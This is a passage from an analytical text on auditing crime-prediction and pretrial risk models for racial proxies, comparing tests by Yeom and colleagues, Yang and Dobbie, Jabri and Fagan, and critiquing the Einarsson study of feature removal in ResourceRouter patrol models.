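| Poverty term | 0.10 | 2.07 |
| Railway term | 0.05 | 3.57 |
| Both terms in full (the whole model) | 0.76 | 1.00 |
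| Poverty term and three quarters of the railway term | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Neither term alone tracks race closely, but the railway term cancels the 20-point gap in poverty between the two sides, and the remaining variation follows the Black share almost perfectly. Each term alone has an influence above 1 because the two partly offset each other, so each varies more than the final score.

If the model added 3 for the northern side instead of subtracting it, the poverty term alone would be the strongest component, with an association of 0.10. The two features predict race equally well in both cases, so a test that only measures how well they predict race would give the same result for both models.

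With two features, an auditor can try different fractions by hand. For larger models, Yeom and colleagues use an optimisation program that finds the most influential component whose association with race is above a chosen threshold. It runs once for components that rise with the race measure and once for those that fall. The exact version sometimes stops early, so they also offer a faster approximation. The approximation overestimates influence, by about three to four times in one of their tests, so it can raise false alarms, but it does not miss proxies.

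### Two tests on crime data

In one experiment, Yeom and colleagues used the Communities and Crime dataset, which combines 1990 census data with 1995 FBI crime figures for 1,994 American communities. They removed the race variables and any others with missing values, then used linear regression to predict the violent crime rate from the remaining 90 features. They measured race as the percentage of residents who were Black minus the percentage who were white.

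This measure had an association of 0.48 with violent crime and 0.65 with the model's predictions. The researchers conclude that the model amplified the bias. But some of the increase from 0.48 to 0.65 is expected with any regression, because its predictions leave out much of the random variation in crime that weakens the correlation.

The model contained very strong proxies for race. One combined 58 of the 90 features and had an influence of 0.34 at an association threshold of 0.85, equivalent to an ordinary correlation of 0.92. The single feature most closely associated with race had an association of 0.73, equivalent to a correlation of 0.85.

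Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, so it varied 14.5 times as much as the predictions. Other terms in the model cancelled most of that variation. When features are strongly correlated, a regression can give two of them large weights with opposite signs, so each has a huge influence even if the pair barely changes the score. An auditor who finds a component like this should check how much of its variation remains in the full score before treating it as serious.

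The second experiment used Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a police model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. The model used eight features, including age, past arrests for violent offences and gang membership. Yeom and colleagues had no access to the model, but they had a public file of the features, scores and race of 398,684 people. They fitted a linear regression to the scores of the 290,085 Black and white people with complete records. The regression explained about 80% of the variation in scores, and they searched it for proxies in place of the police model.

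The researchers found only weak proxies for race. At an association threshold of 0.01, the most influential component had an influence of 0.88. This fell to 0.11 at a threshold of 0.03 and to less than 0.01 at 0.05. The researchers advise against setting either the association threshold or the influence threshold much above 0.05. With both at 0.05, the substitute model has no proxy for race.

An auditor using this method can also exempt one feature whose use seems justified. The auditor then disregards any proxy that disappears when that feature is left out, unless the proxy is much more closely associated with race than the feature is. With gang membership exempt, every remaining component in the Chicago model had an association with race below 0.033. In the Communities and Crime model, exempting any one feature made little difference because other features carried nearly the same information.

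The number and kind of features probably explain much of the contrast. One model had 90 features, mostly socioeconomic, that could combine into a proxy, while the other had eight about individuals and their records. But the first also modeled towns and the second individuals, and correlations with race tend to be stronger across areas than across people, as Robinson found for illiteracy. The town model would therefore tend to show stronger proxies even if the two used similar features. The Chicago list was also built from arrest records, so the test could not detect racial differences in who was arrested.

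The substitute model also adds some doubt because it left a fifth of the variation in scores unexplained. An auditor using such a model can check whether the unexplained part correlates with race. A clear correlation would mean the model has missed part of a proxy.

The crime figures in the first experiment were 23 years old when the paper appeared, and they cover whole communities rather than cells within a city. The experiments show that the method works on real data, but the strengths they report are a poor guide to what an auditor would find in a current patrol model.

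### Adapting the test to boosted trees

A boosted-tree model has no single weight for each feature, so an auditor can't apply the linear formulas directly. Yeom and colleagues built their definition on an earlier one by Anupam Datta and colleagues, which measures influence in classification models by swapping in values from other cases and recording how often the output changes. The same idea works for a patrol model's scores.

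The auditor gives each block group the whole set of census features from another block group at random, keeps everything else the same, and rescores the cells. After many repeats, the average for each cell estimates what it would score without its own census figures. Subtracting that from the original score leaves the census component:

$$P(x) = F(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} F\big(x^{(m)}\big)$$

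Here $F(x)$ is the cell's original score, and $x^{(m)}$ is the same row with the census features from random draw number $m$. The auditor can then calculate $P$'s influence and its association with the Black share as before. In a linear model, $P$ equals the sum of the census terms plus a constant. The sign of $P$'s ordinary correlation with the Black share shows whether the census features raise or lower scores in Black areas.

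Some swaps in this adaptation produce combinations that don't exist in the city, such as a downtown cell with the rents and household sizes of an outer suburb, and the model's scores for them may mean little. The auditor also tests only the sets of features they choose to swap, whereas the linear method searches every weighted combination. Einarsson and colleagues used a simpler method that combines correlation with gain, which is quicker but considers features one at a time.

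### Fitting the model with race and then holding race constant

Economists have a different test, which compares two versions of the model and builds on the omitted-variable bias described earlier. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, apply a method by Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor to the risk scores that courts use before trial. They first fit the model with race included:

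$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1X + \beta_2R + \varepsilon$$

Here $X$ stands for the other features and $R$ for race. They then make predictions with the same value of race for everybody, namely the average $\bar{R}$:

$$\hat{Y} = \hat\beta_0 + \hat\beta_1X + \hat\beta_2\bar{R}$$

Including race when fitting the model keeps the other features from absorbing its effect. Setting race to the same value for everyone when making predictions ensures that two people who differ only in race get the same score. The proxy effect is the difference between these predictions and those of a model fitted without race.

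Yang and Dobbie illustrate the proxy effect with 100 imaginary defendants, half of them Black and half white. Of the Black defendants, 80% have a criminal record, compared with 30% of the white defendants. A record raises the predicted chance of missing a court date by 70.7 percentage points in a model without race, and by 54.1 points in a model that includes it. The model without race predicts an average risk of 67% for Black defendants and 32% for white defendants. Holding race constant changes these averages to 64% and 37%. The gap falls from 35 points to 27, so the proxy effect accounts for 8 points. The other 27 come from the difference in criminal records, which the method does not remove.

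Such a change can reverse the ranking of two areas in a patrol model. Suppose each percentage point of poverty adds 0.8 to an area's score in a model without race and 0.5 when race is held constant. One area has 40% poverty and the other has 10%, but the second area's crime history adds 20 more to its score than the first area's does in both models. The poorer area then scores 4 higher than the other in the model without race and 5 lower when race is held constant.

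Yang and Dobbie tested the method on 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. All the defendants were Black or white men released before trial, and the model predicted whether they would fail to appear in court. Every feature they used, including age, charges and criminal record, was correlated with race, so a rule against race-correlated features would have excluded all of them.

They then simulated releasing the half of defendants with the lowest scores.

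| Model | Black share of those released | Share of those released who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Uses race directly | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Fitted without race | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Fitted with race, then race held constant | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Fitted on white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Black men made up 76% of all defendants, so holding race constant closed only about a seventh of the gap between that figure and the 69.5% under the ordinary model. The researchers estimated that holding race constant across the whole city would still have led to the release of about 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years, with 76 more missed court appearances. The difference between the two models fell to 0.4 percentage points when 70% of defendants were released and to almost zero when 90% were.

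These results concern people rather than places, and they offer little evidence about income as a proxy. The only economic feature was average income in the county of arrest, and New York City has only five counties. The weight on income was 0.4 percentage points per $10,000 in the model without race and 0.5 in the model with race. A patrol model that used income for each block group could behave very differently.

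For a patrol model, the auditor would add the Black share of each cell's residents as a feature, retrain the model, set the share to the city average in every cell, and rank the cells again. In a tree-based model, race and poverty can serve for the same splits, and small changes in the training data can decide which one the trees use. The legal scholar Talia Gillis raised a similar objection to using this method with lasso regression, which drops features that add little. Race stayed in the model for some random samples of the data and dropped out for others. An auditor should therefore retrain on many samples and report how much the result varies.

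Yang and Dobbie suggest fitting the model only on white defendants when police bias may have distorted the records of Black people more than those of white people. The equivalent for a patrol model would be to fit it on mostly white areas and apply it to the whole city. But many large cities have no very poor white neighbourhoods, so the model would have to extrapolate the relationship between poverty and crime to the poverty levels found in the poorest Black neighbourhoods.

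Holding race constant also can't correct records that are biased by income. In city B of the earlier example, the weight on poverty would stay the same. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge a similar limit for criminal records that reflect discriminatory policing, and say they know of no systematic way to correct those records.

### Comparing the effect on accuracy with the effect on the racial gap

*Predictive Power at What Cost?* (Jabri, 2019) also studies people rather than places, but it considers census features. It examines COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, using data on 4,775 male defendants in Broward County, Florida. Because the formula is secret, Jabri fitted a regression to the scores using each man's age, charges and criminal record, along with five measures of his census tract: the Black share, the Hispanic share, poverty, education and labour force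 participation.

Jabri then divided the difference in average scores between Black and white defendants into parts. The part that goes with the tract measures is

$$\frac{\sum_j \hat{a}_j\,(\bar{N}_{j,\text{Black}} - \bar{N}_{j,\text{white}})}{\text{Black average score} - \text{white average score}}$$

where $\hat{a}_j$ is the weight of tract measure $j$ and the $\bar{N}$ terms are its averages for the two groups. The five measures accounted for 3.7% of the variation in scores that the regression explained, but for 21% of the gap between Black and white defendants. Working through the paper's figures, poverty supplies nearly half of that 21% and the tract's Black share about a third.

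Jabri tested how much the neighbourhood information added to accuracy by estimating its contribution in one half of the data and subtracting it from the scores in the other half. The number of men labelled high risk was kept the same. The original scores correctly classified 62.8% of defendants and the adjusted scores 62.5%. Among Black men who were not rearrested within two years, the share wrongly labelled high risk fell from 50.7% to 47.5%. Among white men who were not rearrested, it rose from 21.9% to 27.1%. The gap between the two error rates narrowed from 29 percentage points to 20, mostly because more white men were wrongly labelled.

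The main uncertainty is whether COMPAS uses the neighbourhood in the way the regression suggests. Its questionnaire covers friends' criminal records, schooling and crime in the area, and Jabri did not have defendants' answers. If those answers correlate with where a defendant lives, the regression attributes some of their effect to the census tract. Someone auditing a patrol model who knows all its features can avoid this problem by removing the census features and retraining the model. Jabri's paper was also still under revision in 2019.

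An auditor can easily apply the same comparison to a patrol model by measuring how much each group of features contributes to accuracy and to the racial gap in scores. The results may differ from those for a model that scores defendants. A tract's poverty rate is only indirect information about one defendant, but it directly describes the area that a patrol model scores, so it could add much more to the patrol model's accuracy.

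### Newer tests and a stricter definition

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) proposes a legal test that also begins by adding the protected characteristic to the model. In its example, a bank predicts loan defaults from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts, each of which explains half of the variation in defaults. When a statistician adds marital status, it explains all the variation and the other two variables explain none, so both were proxies for marital status.

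Real features seldom lose all their predictive power, so Fagan compares models by their total proxy power. If two models predict equally well, the one that relies less on proxies is preferable. The auditor doesn't have to classify each feature as either a proxy or not, but does need a second model for comparison.

Some regulators define a proxy more strictly. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), which proposes a measure of how strongly any type of feature is related to a demographic group, cites the US Federal Reserve's view that a proxy predicts the outcome only through its link with the group. This is close to Kraemer's definition, and few census features would meet it. In the earlier example, the slope on poverty fell from 0.8 to 0.5 when race entered the regression. Poverty kept most of its predictive power, so it would not be a proxy under the Federal Reserve's definition. It would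 still be a proxy under the definition by Yeom and colleagues in any model whose scores it moved substantially, because its correlation of 0.72 with the Black share is an association of 0.52.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (2025) uses logic to test single decisions against a set of known facts about how features relate to one another. One of its theorems shows that the test cannot find a proxy if those facts don't include the protected characteristic. Statistical tests have the same limit in practice, so a company that has deleted race from its data and never adds a measure of it for auditing cannot check for proxies.

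### What each test needs and misses

| Test | What the auditor needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting race from the features | Features and race measure | Whether the crime model uses the information |
| Association and influence (Yeom and colleagues) | Features, race measure, and the weights of a linear model or scores to fit a substitute | Curved relationships and combinations that a linear model can't represent |
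| Swapping census features | Features, race measure and the ability to run the model | Proxies formed with features outside the chosen set |
| Holding race constant (Yang and Dobbie) | Training data with crime labels, race measure and the ability to retrain | Bias that follows poverty whatever the residents' race |
| Accuracy against racial gap (Jabri) | Scores, outcomes, race measure and as many features as possible | The true source of an effect, if important features are missing |
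| Loss of predictive power (Fagan) | Training data with outcomes and race measure | Features that carry race but also predict for other reasons, if the auditor requires a complete loss |

The choice of test often depends on what access the auditor has. An auditor who has only the scores and the features can fit a substitute model, but should use trees rather than a regression if the original model uses trees, and should report how much of the variation in scores the substitute explains. An auditor who is allowed to run the model on altered data can do the swapping test without the company disclosing its code. Retraining requires the most cooperation, but it is the only way to measure how the weight on poverty changes when race is in the model.

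None of these tests can separate real crime from uneven recording, because they all use the same crime records or scores derived from them.

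## Removing flagged variables and retraining the model

The usual remedy for a feature that acts as a proxy for race is to delete it and retrain the model. But boosted trees split on whatever features remain, so a model retrained without the poverty rate may rely more on unemployment or the distance to a motorway, and that feature can then become a proxy. An auditor therefore has to check the retrained model too, and may need several rounds of removal.

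Einarsson and colleagues automated these rounds and applied them to ResourceRouter's crime models in a study posted in January 2024, which they describe as exploratory. Outsiders can check much of the study against its code and detailed results, which don't support some of its claims.

### The cities and the models

The models came from four American police agencies, which the researchers identify only by letter and region.

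| City | Region | Black | Hispanic | White alone | Non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | West | 5.1% | 53.0% | 44.9% | 57.0% |
| B | Midwest | 22.5% | 16.6% | 54.0% | 47.7% |
| C | Southeast | 9.0% | 6.0% | 75.9% | 26.9% |
| D | Northeast | 15.3% | 26.6% | 50.3% | 52.9% |

None of the cities is more than a quarter Black, so the results may not carry over to a city like Detroit.

The researchers modelled only gunfire in City B, and between four and six crimes in each of the other cities. The results tables list 23 combinations of city, crime and threshold, although the text gives 24. The researchers repeated 21 of these combinations ten times, one six times and one twice. In each repetition they ran the removal procedure separately for the Black, Hispanic, white and non-white shares, for a total of 872 sequences of removal and retraining.

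Einarsson and colleagues count 2,804 model runs, but the identical rows in their results tables suggest that they trained closer to 1,900 models. Their code trains the starting model only once per repetition and records it under all four race measures. It also copies the old result whenever the first step finds nothing to remove.

Every sequence starts from the full set of features and uses a single race measure, so no model in the study had features removed for both the Black and the Hispanic share. A police department in a city like D would probably want to account for both shares, which would remove more features and leave fewer to replace them.

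### How the procedure removes features

The procedure starts by training a model on all the features, recording each feature's gain and calculating its correlation with the race measure. The first cut removes every feature with an absolute correlation of at least 0.5 and a gain below 0.1. These features contribute little to the current model, but they could become important once others are removed.

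After retraining, the procedure gives each remaining feature a score that combines its gain $g$ and its correlation $r$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\ln(2 + 10gr + 20gr^3) - 0.69}{2}$$

The method removes all features that score above a threshold, retrains the model, and repeats. The researchers tried thresholds of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3, partly because different crimes have different costs.

The number 0.69 is close to the natural logarithm of 2, so a feature with no gain or no correlation scores about 0. The cubed term gives extra weight to strong correlations. Doubling $r$ doubles $10gr$ but makes $20gr^3$ eight times as large.

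| Gain | Correlation | Score | Thresholds at which the feature goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3 |
| 0.05 | −0.6 | −0.15 | None |
| 0.15 | −0.8 | Undefined | None |

The table applies only the formula. In practice, the first cut would already have removed the features with a gain of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.6 or −0.6. The feature with a gain of 0.30 hardly correlates with race, but the lowest threshold still removes it because the model relies on it so heavily. A count of past crimes could easily be such a feature.

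The logarithm makes the rule look more complicated than it is. It doesn't change the order of the scores, so an auditor can drop it and get the same removals from a simpler rule:

$$g\,(r + 2r^3) > 0.020,\ 0.069 \text{ or } 0.163$$

for thresholds of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3 respectively. A feature with a correlation of 0.5 goes if its gain is above about 0.03, 0.09 or 0.22.

The first cut removes most features with correlations above 0.5, so the later rounds mainly affect features with weaker correlations. At a threshold of 0.3, no model in the study lost any features after the first cut. At 0.15, only the burglary model in city D lost any.

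Later rounds are needed because removing one feature can raise the gain of another. For example, suppose the share of unemployed people has a correlation of 0.45 with the Black share and a gain of 0.01. Its score is 0.02, below the threshold of 0.05, so it stays in the model. After the procedure removes the poverty rate, the retrained trees use unemployment more, and its gain rises to 0.05. Its score is now 0.07, so the next round removes it. Einarsson and colleagues report that a feature's gain often rose sharply after related features were removed.

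### When the procedure stops

A sequence ends when no feature scores above the threshold, when it has gone through five rounds of removal after the first cut, or when the AUC falls by more than 10%.

The 10% rule is loose enough to let the AUC fall from 0.90 to 0.81, which would remove almost a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.5). The code is looser still, because it compares each model with the one from the previous round instead of the original. Five falls of 9% in a row would take the AUC from 0.90 to 0.56 without stopping the procedure. No such decline happened, and no fall in the results tables was large enough to trigger the rule.

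Of the 322 sequences that went beyond the first cut, 114 (35%) reached the five-round limit. The code doesn't check the features again after the fifth round, so some of those final models may still have contained features above the threshold. The researchers chose the limit to save computing time and argue that it was enough, because only 114 of the 2,804 model runs, or 3.9% by their calculation, completed all five rounds. But that total includes every starting and intermediate model.

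### Where the description and the code differ

The published code differs from the researchers' description in several places, and some of the differences change which features the procedure removes.

| Step | Description | Published code |
|---|---|---|
| Type of correlation | Spearman's | Pearson's, by default |
| First cut | Gain above 0.1 in the methods section, low gain elsewhere | Gain below 0.1 |
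| Sign of the correlation | Not discussed | Ignored in the first cut, kept in later rounds |
| Limit on lost accuracy | A fall of more than 10% | A fall of more than 10% from the previous round |
| Census areas | Tracts | Block groups |
| Poverty | Share of the population below the poverty level | Poor families divided by all residents |

The sign of the correlation matters most. Suppose median income has a correlation of −0.6 with the Black share and a gain of 0.12. The first cut keeps income because its gain is above 0.1. In later rounds its score is −0.48, far below any threshold, so it is never removed. If the code had ignored the sign, the score would have been 0.24, and the code would have removed income at a threshold of 0.05 or 0.15.

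With an even stronger negative correlation, the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined, so the feature gets no score. At a correlation of −0.8, this happens once the gain passes about 0.11. The code removes only features that score above the threshold, so it also keeps those without a score. The procedure can therefore keep the features an auditor should worry about most, those that track race closely and strongly affect the predictions, if they are negatively correlated with the race measure.

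The results suggest that the researchers' own runs had this fault, not just the published code. The white and non-white shares are nearly mirror images, so a rule that ignored the sign would treat them almost identically. In city B's gunfire model, at a threshold of 0.05, the non-white share led to as many as five rounds of removal after the first cut, while the white share led to none. Anyone who adapts the procedure can use the same comparison as a test, since a correct version should remove nearly the same features for both measures.

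It is less clear which type of correlation Einarsson and colleagues used. They write that they used Spearman's, but their code calls R's standard correlation function without naming a method, and that function then calculates Pearson's, according to R Documentation's *Correlation, Variance and Covariance (Matrices)*. The choice can determine whether a feature is removed. In the earlier city with ten mostly Black block groups out of 100, the correlation between poverty and the Black share was above 0.5 with Pearson's method but not with Spearman's.

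For the first cut, the code is probably right and the methods section is probably wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers explain why they remove features with low gain, and the comments in the code match that explanation. If they had removed only features with a gain above 0.1, most of the race-correlated features would have stayed.

The script measures poverty with a Census Bureau count of families, which leaves out students in shared houses. Those students weaken the official poverty rate's correlation with race in university cities, so the script's measure may track race more closely there.

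The script counts multiracial residents twice in the non-white share, but this seems to have had little effect on the first cut. The white share excludes multiracial residents, yet for every type of crime it passed a correlation of 0.5 with as many features as the non-white share did.

### Which features tracked race

The researchers counted 212 correlations above 0.5 across the four race measures, regardless of gain. The counts for the most frequent features are below.

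| Feature | Black share | Hispanic share | Non-white share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people below the poverty level | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Density of people below the poverty level | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Share of homes rented | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| Median rent | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Median household income | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Column of the map grid | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Distance to a motorway | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Distance to a motorway slip road | 6 | 0 | 6 |

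Einarsson and colleagues single out poverty as a proxy for the Black share, renting for the white and non-white shares, and income for the Hispanic share. These variables have the highest counts for each measure, but the counts exaggerate the evidence because a grid cell's poverty rate and Black share are the same whether the model predicts burglary or robbery. If poverty passes 0.5 in one of a city's models, it will normally pass in the others too.

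Most of the sixes in the table almost certainly come from City C alone, which was counted once for each of its six crime models. For example, the correlation between motorways and the Black share of the population passed 0.5 in all six of these models. Motorways may not indicate anything about race in any other city.

The results are clearer when counted by city rather than by model. Judging from the crime types and the results tables, poverty's association with the Black share passed 0.5 in three of the four cities (A, B and C). Renting's association with the non-white share passed 0.5 in at least two, C and D. Income's association with the Hispanic share did so in at least A and D, which have the largest Hispanic populations. This is reasonable evidence that all three variables need checking, but four cities are too few to establish how often these associations occur elsewhere.

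The grid column is the cell's east-west position, so in city C the non-white share must change from one side of the city to the other. Even with the column removed, the trees can still identify which part of the city a cell is in by combining the row number with dozens of distances to banks, schools, hospitals and roads.

Some economic features never exceeded 0.5, including the shares of unemployed people, people without a high-school education and vacant homes. All of them remained after the first round of removals, although later rounds may have removed some. Those left in the model could provide some of the information that poverty had provided.

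Only two counts of past crime had correlations that passed 0.5. Both covered the previous 364 days and were correlated with the Hispanic share in a car-theft model. One likely reason so few passed is that the code calculates correlations across rows that each cover a single shift, where counts over a few days are mostly zero.

Suppose half of a city's cells are in a Black area and half are in a white area. A cell averages 0.04 burglaries every three days in the Black area and 0.02 in the white area. If burglaries happen at random at those rates, a cell's three-day count has a correlation of only 0.06 with the area's race, because the random variation in counts is much larger than the difference between the areas. Over 364 days, the averages rise to about 4.9 and 2.4, and the correlation rises to 0.54.

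The yearly and three-day counts reflect the same crime pattern, but only the yearly count would fail a correlation threshold of 0.5. The procedure would remove it and keep the three-day count, along with the 7, 14 and 28-day counts, which together contain much of the same information. A rule that tests one feature at a time is therefore much more likely to remove census figures, which stay fixed, than short-term crime counts that correlate with race just as strongly over the long run. An auditor can reduce this problem by averaging each cell's crime counts over a year before calculating the correlation.

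### Accuracy before and after

Einarsson and colleagues write that removing the race-correlated features "did significantly degrade" the models' performance, but in the next sentence they report no significant change in any of the four cities. The tables mostly support the second statement, so the first is probably missing the word "not".

These are some of the longest sequences, all at the strictest threshold of 0.05. The figures are average AUCs on the six months of data held back for testing.

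| City and crime | Race measure | All features | After the first cut | After the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, gunfire | Hispanic share | 0.723 | 0.725 | 0.719 |
| A, robbery | Black share | 0.907 | 0.887 | 0.908 |
| B, gunfire | Black share | 0.828 | 0.829 | 0.827 |
| C, violent crime | Black share | 0.869 | 0.869 | 0.870 |
| D, burglary | Hispanic share | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.836 |
| D, car theft | Hispanic share | 0.866 | 0.862 | 0.871 |
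| D, larceny | Hispanic share | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.907 |

Most changes are smaller than 0.01, which means the model puts fewer than one extra pair in 100 in the wrong order. Some models improved slightly. The averages for late rounds include only the repetitions that got that far, so they don't always cover the same runs as the starting figures.

The worst result came from robbery in city A, where the AUC fell from an average of 0.907 to 0.861 after the third round of removal for the Black share. The 0.861 comes from a single run, which recovered to 0.908 after a fourth round removed more features. If the model had needed information in the features it lost earlier, removing more should not have restored the AUC, so the drop was probably due to random variation in training.

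Such accidents matter to a police department because it will use one trained model, not the average of ten. With all its features, the robbery model scored between 0.897 and 0.916 in six repetitions. After the first cut of variables flagged for the Black share, it scored between 0.859 and 0.913, and the standard deviation of its scores was about three times as large. An auditor should therefore test the exact model a department plans to use, and retrain it several times to see how much its scores vary.

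Removing the flagged variables caused a smaller but more convincing loss for burglary in city D. After the first round following the first cut, the average over ten repetitions was 0.011 lower than with all the features. That is more than three times the standard error of the difference, and the average stayed below its starting value in every later round. Many departments would still accept a loss that small.

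Each repetition draws a different random sample from the same training data and is tested on the same six months. The standard errors therefore reflect random variation in training, but not how the models' performance would vary in another year or city.

SoundThinking makes a broader claim than the study's results support. In the company's *Leveraging AI for Smarter Policing*, Simen Oestmo, one of the study's authors, writes that developers can remove poverty, renting and income to reduce demographic bias "without compromising predictive accuracy". Oestmo adds that the features to remove vary by city and crime, so each city needs its own analysis. The accuracy claim is roughly right for the models in the study, but the study has no results on whether removing the variables reduced bias in the predictions.

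### Why accuracy held up, and where patrols went

Einarsson and colleagues attribute the stable accuracy to redundancy, meaning that features overlap enough for some to supply the information lost when others are removed. With about 150 features, ResourceRouter has plenty of overlap. The researchers don't know how many features a model needs for the procedure to work.

A linear model shows what redundancy does to the scores. Let $P$ be the poverty rate, $\beta$ its weight in the full model, and $\hat{P}$ the best linear prediction of poverty from the remaining features. If an analyst removes poverty and fits the model again by least squares, the scores change by

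$$\hat{Y}_{\text{full}} - \hat{Y}_{\text{reduced}} = \beta\,(P - \hat{P})$$

A model retrained without poverty loses only the part of poverty that the other features can't predict. If they explain 90% of the variation in poverty, the change in the scores has a standard deviation 32% as large as that of the original poverty term. If they explain 99%, it is 10% as large. Accuracy then falls little because the scores have hardly changed, and patrols would mostly go to the same places.

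A close substitute for poverty will also track race to some extent. If poverty has a correlation of $r$ with the Black share, and the remaining features explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in poverty, then the correlation between $\hat{P}$ and the Black share must be at least

$$r\sqrt{R^2} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-R^2)}$$

If a removed variable has a correlation of 0.6 with race and the remaining features linearly predict it with an $R^2$ of 0.9, that prediction can substitute for the variable and has a correlation of at least 0.32 with race. With an $R^2$ of 0.99, the minimum is 0.52. The substitute can combine many features that are each weakly correlated with race, so each feature could pass the procedure's tests.

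The researchers hope the poverty rate is redundant for a different reason. If poverty is only a stand-in for something like low social mobility, other features might capture that cause without following race as closely. The model could then predict crime just as well without reconstructing the poverty rate, and its scores would depend less on race. This is possible, but stable accuracy is not evidence for it, because the AUC would be just as stable if the model reconstructed the poverty rate from the remaining features.

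Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced model might send patrols to the same places as before, and that calls for service could carry the information that the deleted features supplied. Their standard of fairness is demographic parity, which here means that each racial group receives patrols in proportion to its share of the population. But they didn't measure it, and they don't report which cells the models would have chosen before and after removal or the race of the people living there.

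The missing comparison is between the cells that the original and reduced models select. If a department patrols the original model's 50 highest-scoring cells in each shift, a reduced model with an AUC of 0.90 might choose 48 of the same cells, which would barely change where officers patrol. With the same AUC, it might instead choose only 25 of them and replace the rest with cells in areas that have fewer Black residents.

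## Choosing and justifying the threshold

The proxy threshold can determine whether an audit removes the poverty rate from a patrol model. In the ResourceRouter study, Einarsson and colleagues used a correlation of 0.5 for the first cut and give no reason for that value. For the later rounds, they write that developers must choose constants that cut "neither too few or too many" features. By that standard, a threshold is good if it removes a reasonable number of features, regardless of how their removal affects patrols.

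An auditor can base a threshold on convention, what chance would produce, the accuracy a department is willing to lose, the cost of the crimes, or the inequality in patrols that a city will accept. Only the last of these directly concerns where officers go.

### Conventional labels

The psychologist Jacob Cohen called a correlation of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. He chose these values with typical findings in behavioural science in mind, to help researchers plan sample sizes when they had no better guide. Many fields now use the labels as a general scale. Einarsson and colleagues say their first cut removed features with a "medium to high" correlation with race, but on Cohen's scale that cut would be 0.3.

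Cohen's labels are poorly suited to neighbourhood data because correlations across areas tend to be larger than correlations across people. Robinson found that the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was small on Cohen's scale when he compared individuals, but large when he compared states, even though the data covered the same people.

They also don't measure harm, which depends on the feature's influence as well as its correlation with race. Other researchers have arrived at much stricter thresholds by considering the model instead of the label. Yeom and colleagues, for example, advise against setting the association threshold much above 0.05, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.22.

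### What chance could produce

An auditor can instead set the threshold at the largest correlation that chance would plausibly produce. For 400 independent block groups, the usual formula gives about 0.10. A feature unrelated to race would have a correlation with race further from zero than that only 5% of the time. If clustering means the 400 block groups provide only as much information as 88 independent ones, as in the earlier example, the threshold rises to 0.21.

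The auditor can also find the limit from the city's own map. One way is to shift the map of the Black share a random distance in a random direction, wrapping whatever falls off one edge round to the opposite edge. The Black share stays as clustered as before but no longer lines up with the feature. The auditor does this a thousand times, calculates the correlation with the feature each time, and sets the limit at the value that 95% of the correlations fall below, ignoring their signs. Because cities have rivers and irregular borders, some cells land where nobody lives. If that is a serious problem, the auditor can instead simulate maps with the same degree of clustering.

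If 150 features are unrelated to race, a 5% limit for each will still flag seven or eight of them on average. Recording only the largest of the 150 correlations after each slide, and setting the limit from those maximums, corrects this.

A threshold based on chance helps distinguish a general pattern from a correlation that arose by chance in one city. This distinction matters less to the city's residents than to researchers, because a model can use either kind of correlation.

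The limit also depends on the amount of data. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) noted in a letter about insurance testing that very large samples tend to produce small p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real relationship. A very large city could therefore flag a correlation of 0.05 while a smaller one ignores a correlation of 0.2.

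Survey error is a different kind of chance, and it matters to residents because it can hide a correlation that exists in their city. In an earlier example, a true correlation of 0.65 was measured as 0.46. Setting a threshold therefore includes deciding how to treat the margin of error. With a threshold of 0.5, one auditor might flag any feature whose margin of error extends to 0.5 or above, and another might flag only features whose whole margin lies above 0.5. The first rule would probably flag poverty in that example, and the second would not.

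### How much accuracy to give up

The ResourceRouter procedure was supposed to stop once the AUC had fallen by more than 10%. Einarsson and colleagues suggest a version that gives accuracy a larger role. Developers would set the largest acceptable loss of AUC and the number of features to drop, and the software would adjust the threshold until it reached one of the two limits. Developers would no longer have to guess the right constants.

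The drawback is that the threshold would depend on how much the model's features overlap. In a model with 150 overlapping features, deleting those that track race may hardly reduce accuracy, so the limit on lost accuracy would never take effect. With only ten features, deleting one might reach the limit, and others that track race just as closely would stay. Two cities with the same limit could end up with very different amounts of racial information in their models.

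A percentage of AUC is also hard for a police chief or a city council to judge, and a number of crimes is easier. In Willems's Amsterdam test, the top 3% of the area contained 45 burglaries. If a reduced model's top 3% contained 43, the council could decide whether that loss was acceptable, bearing in mind that patrols would have prevented only some of the other two.

Whether a less discriminatory model is acceptable can depend on what counts as a loss of accuracy, as a dispute in consumer lending shows. Upstart, an American company whose software assesses loan applicants, agreed in 2020 with two advocacy groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model. The last of the firm's four reports, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes an alternative model that had smaller disparities for Black applicants and that the firm believes would probably have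 been workable. The firm argued that an alternative is good enough if its likely performance falls within the range of uncertainty around the existing model's performance. Upstart replied that this standard would reduce accuracy too much, and the two sides never agreed. The firm warned that if an alternative has to match the existing model exactly, lenders may rarely if ever adopt a less discriminatory one.

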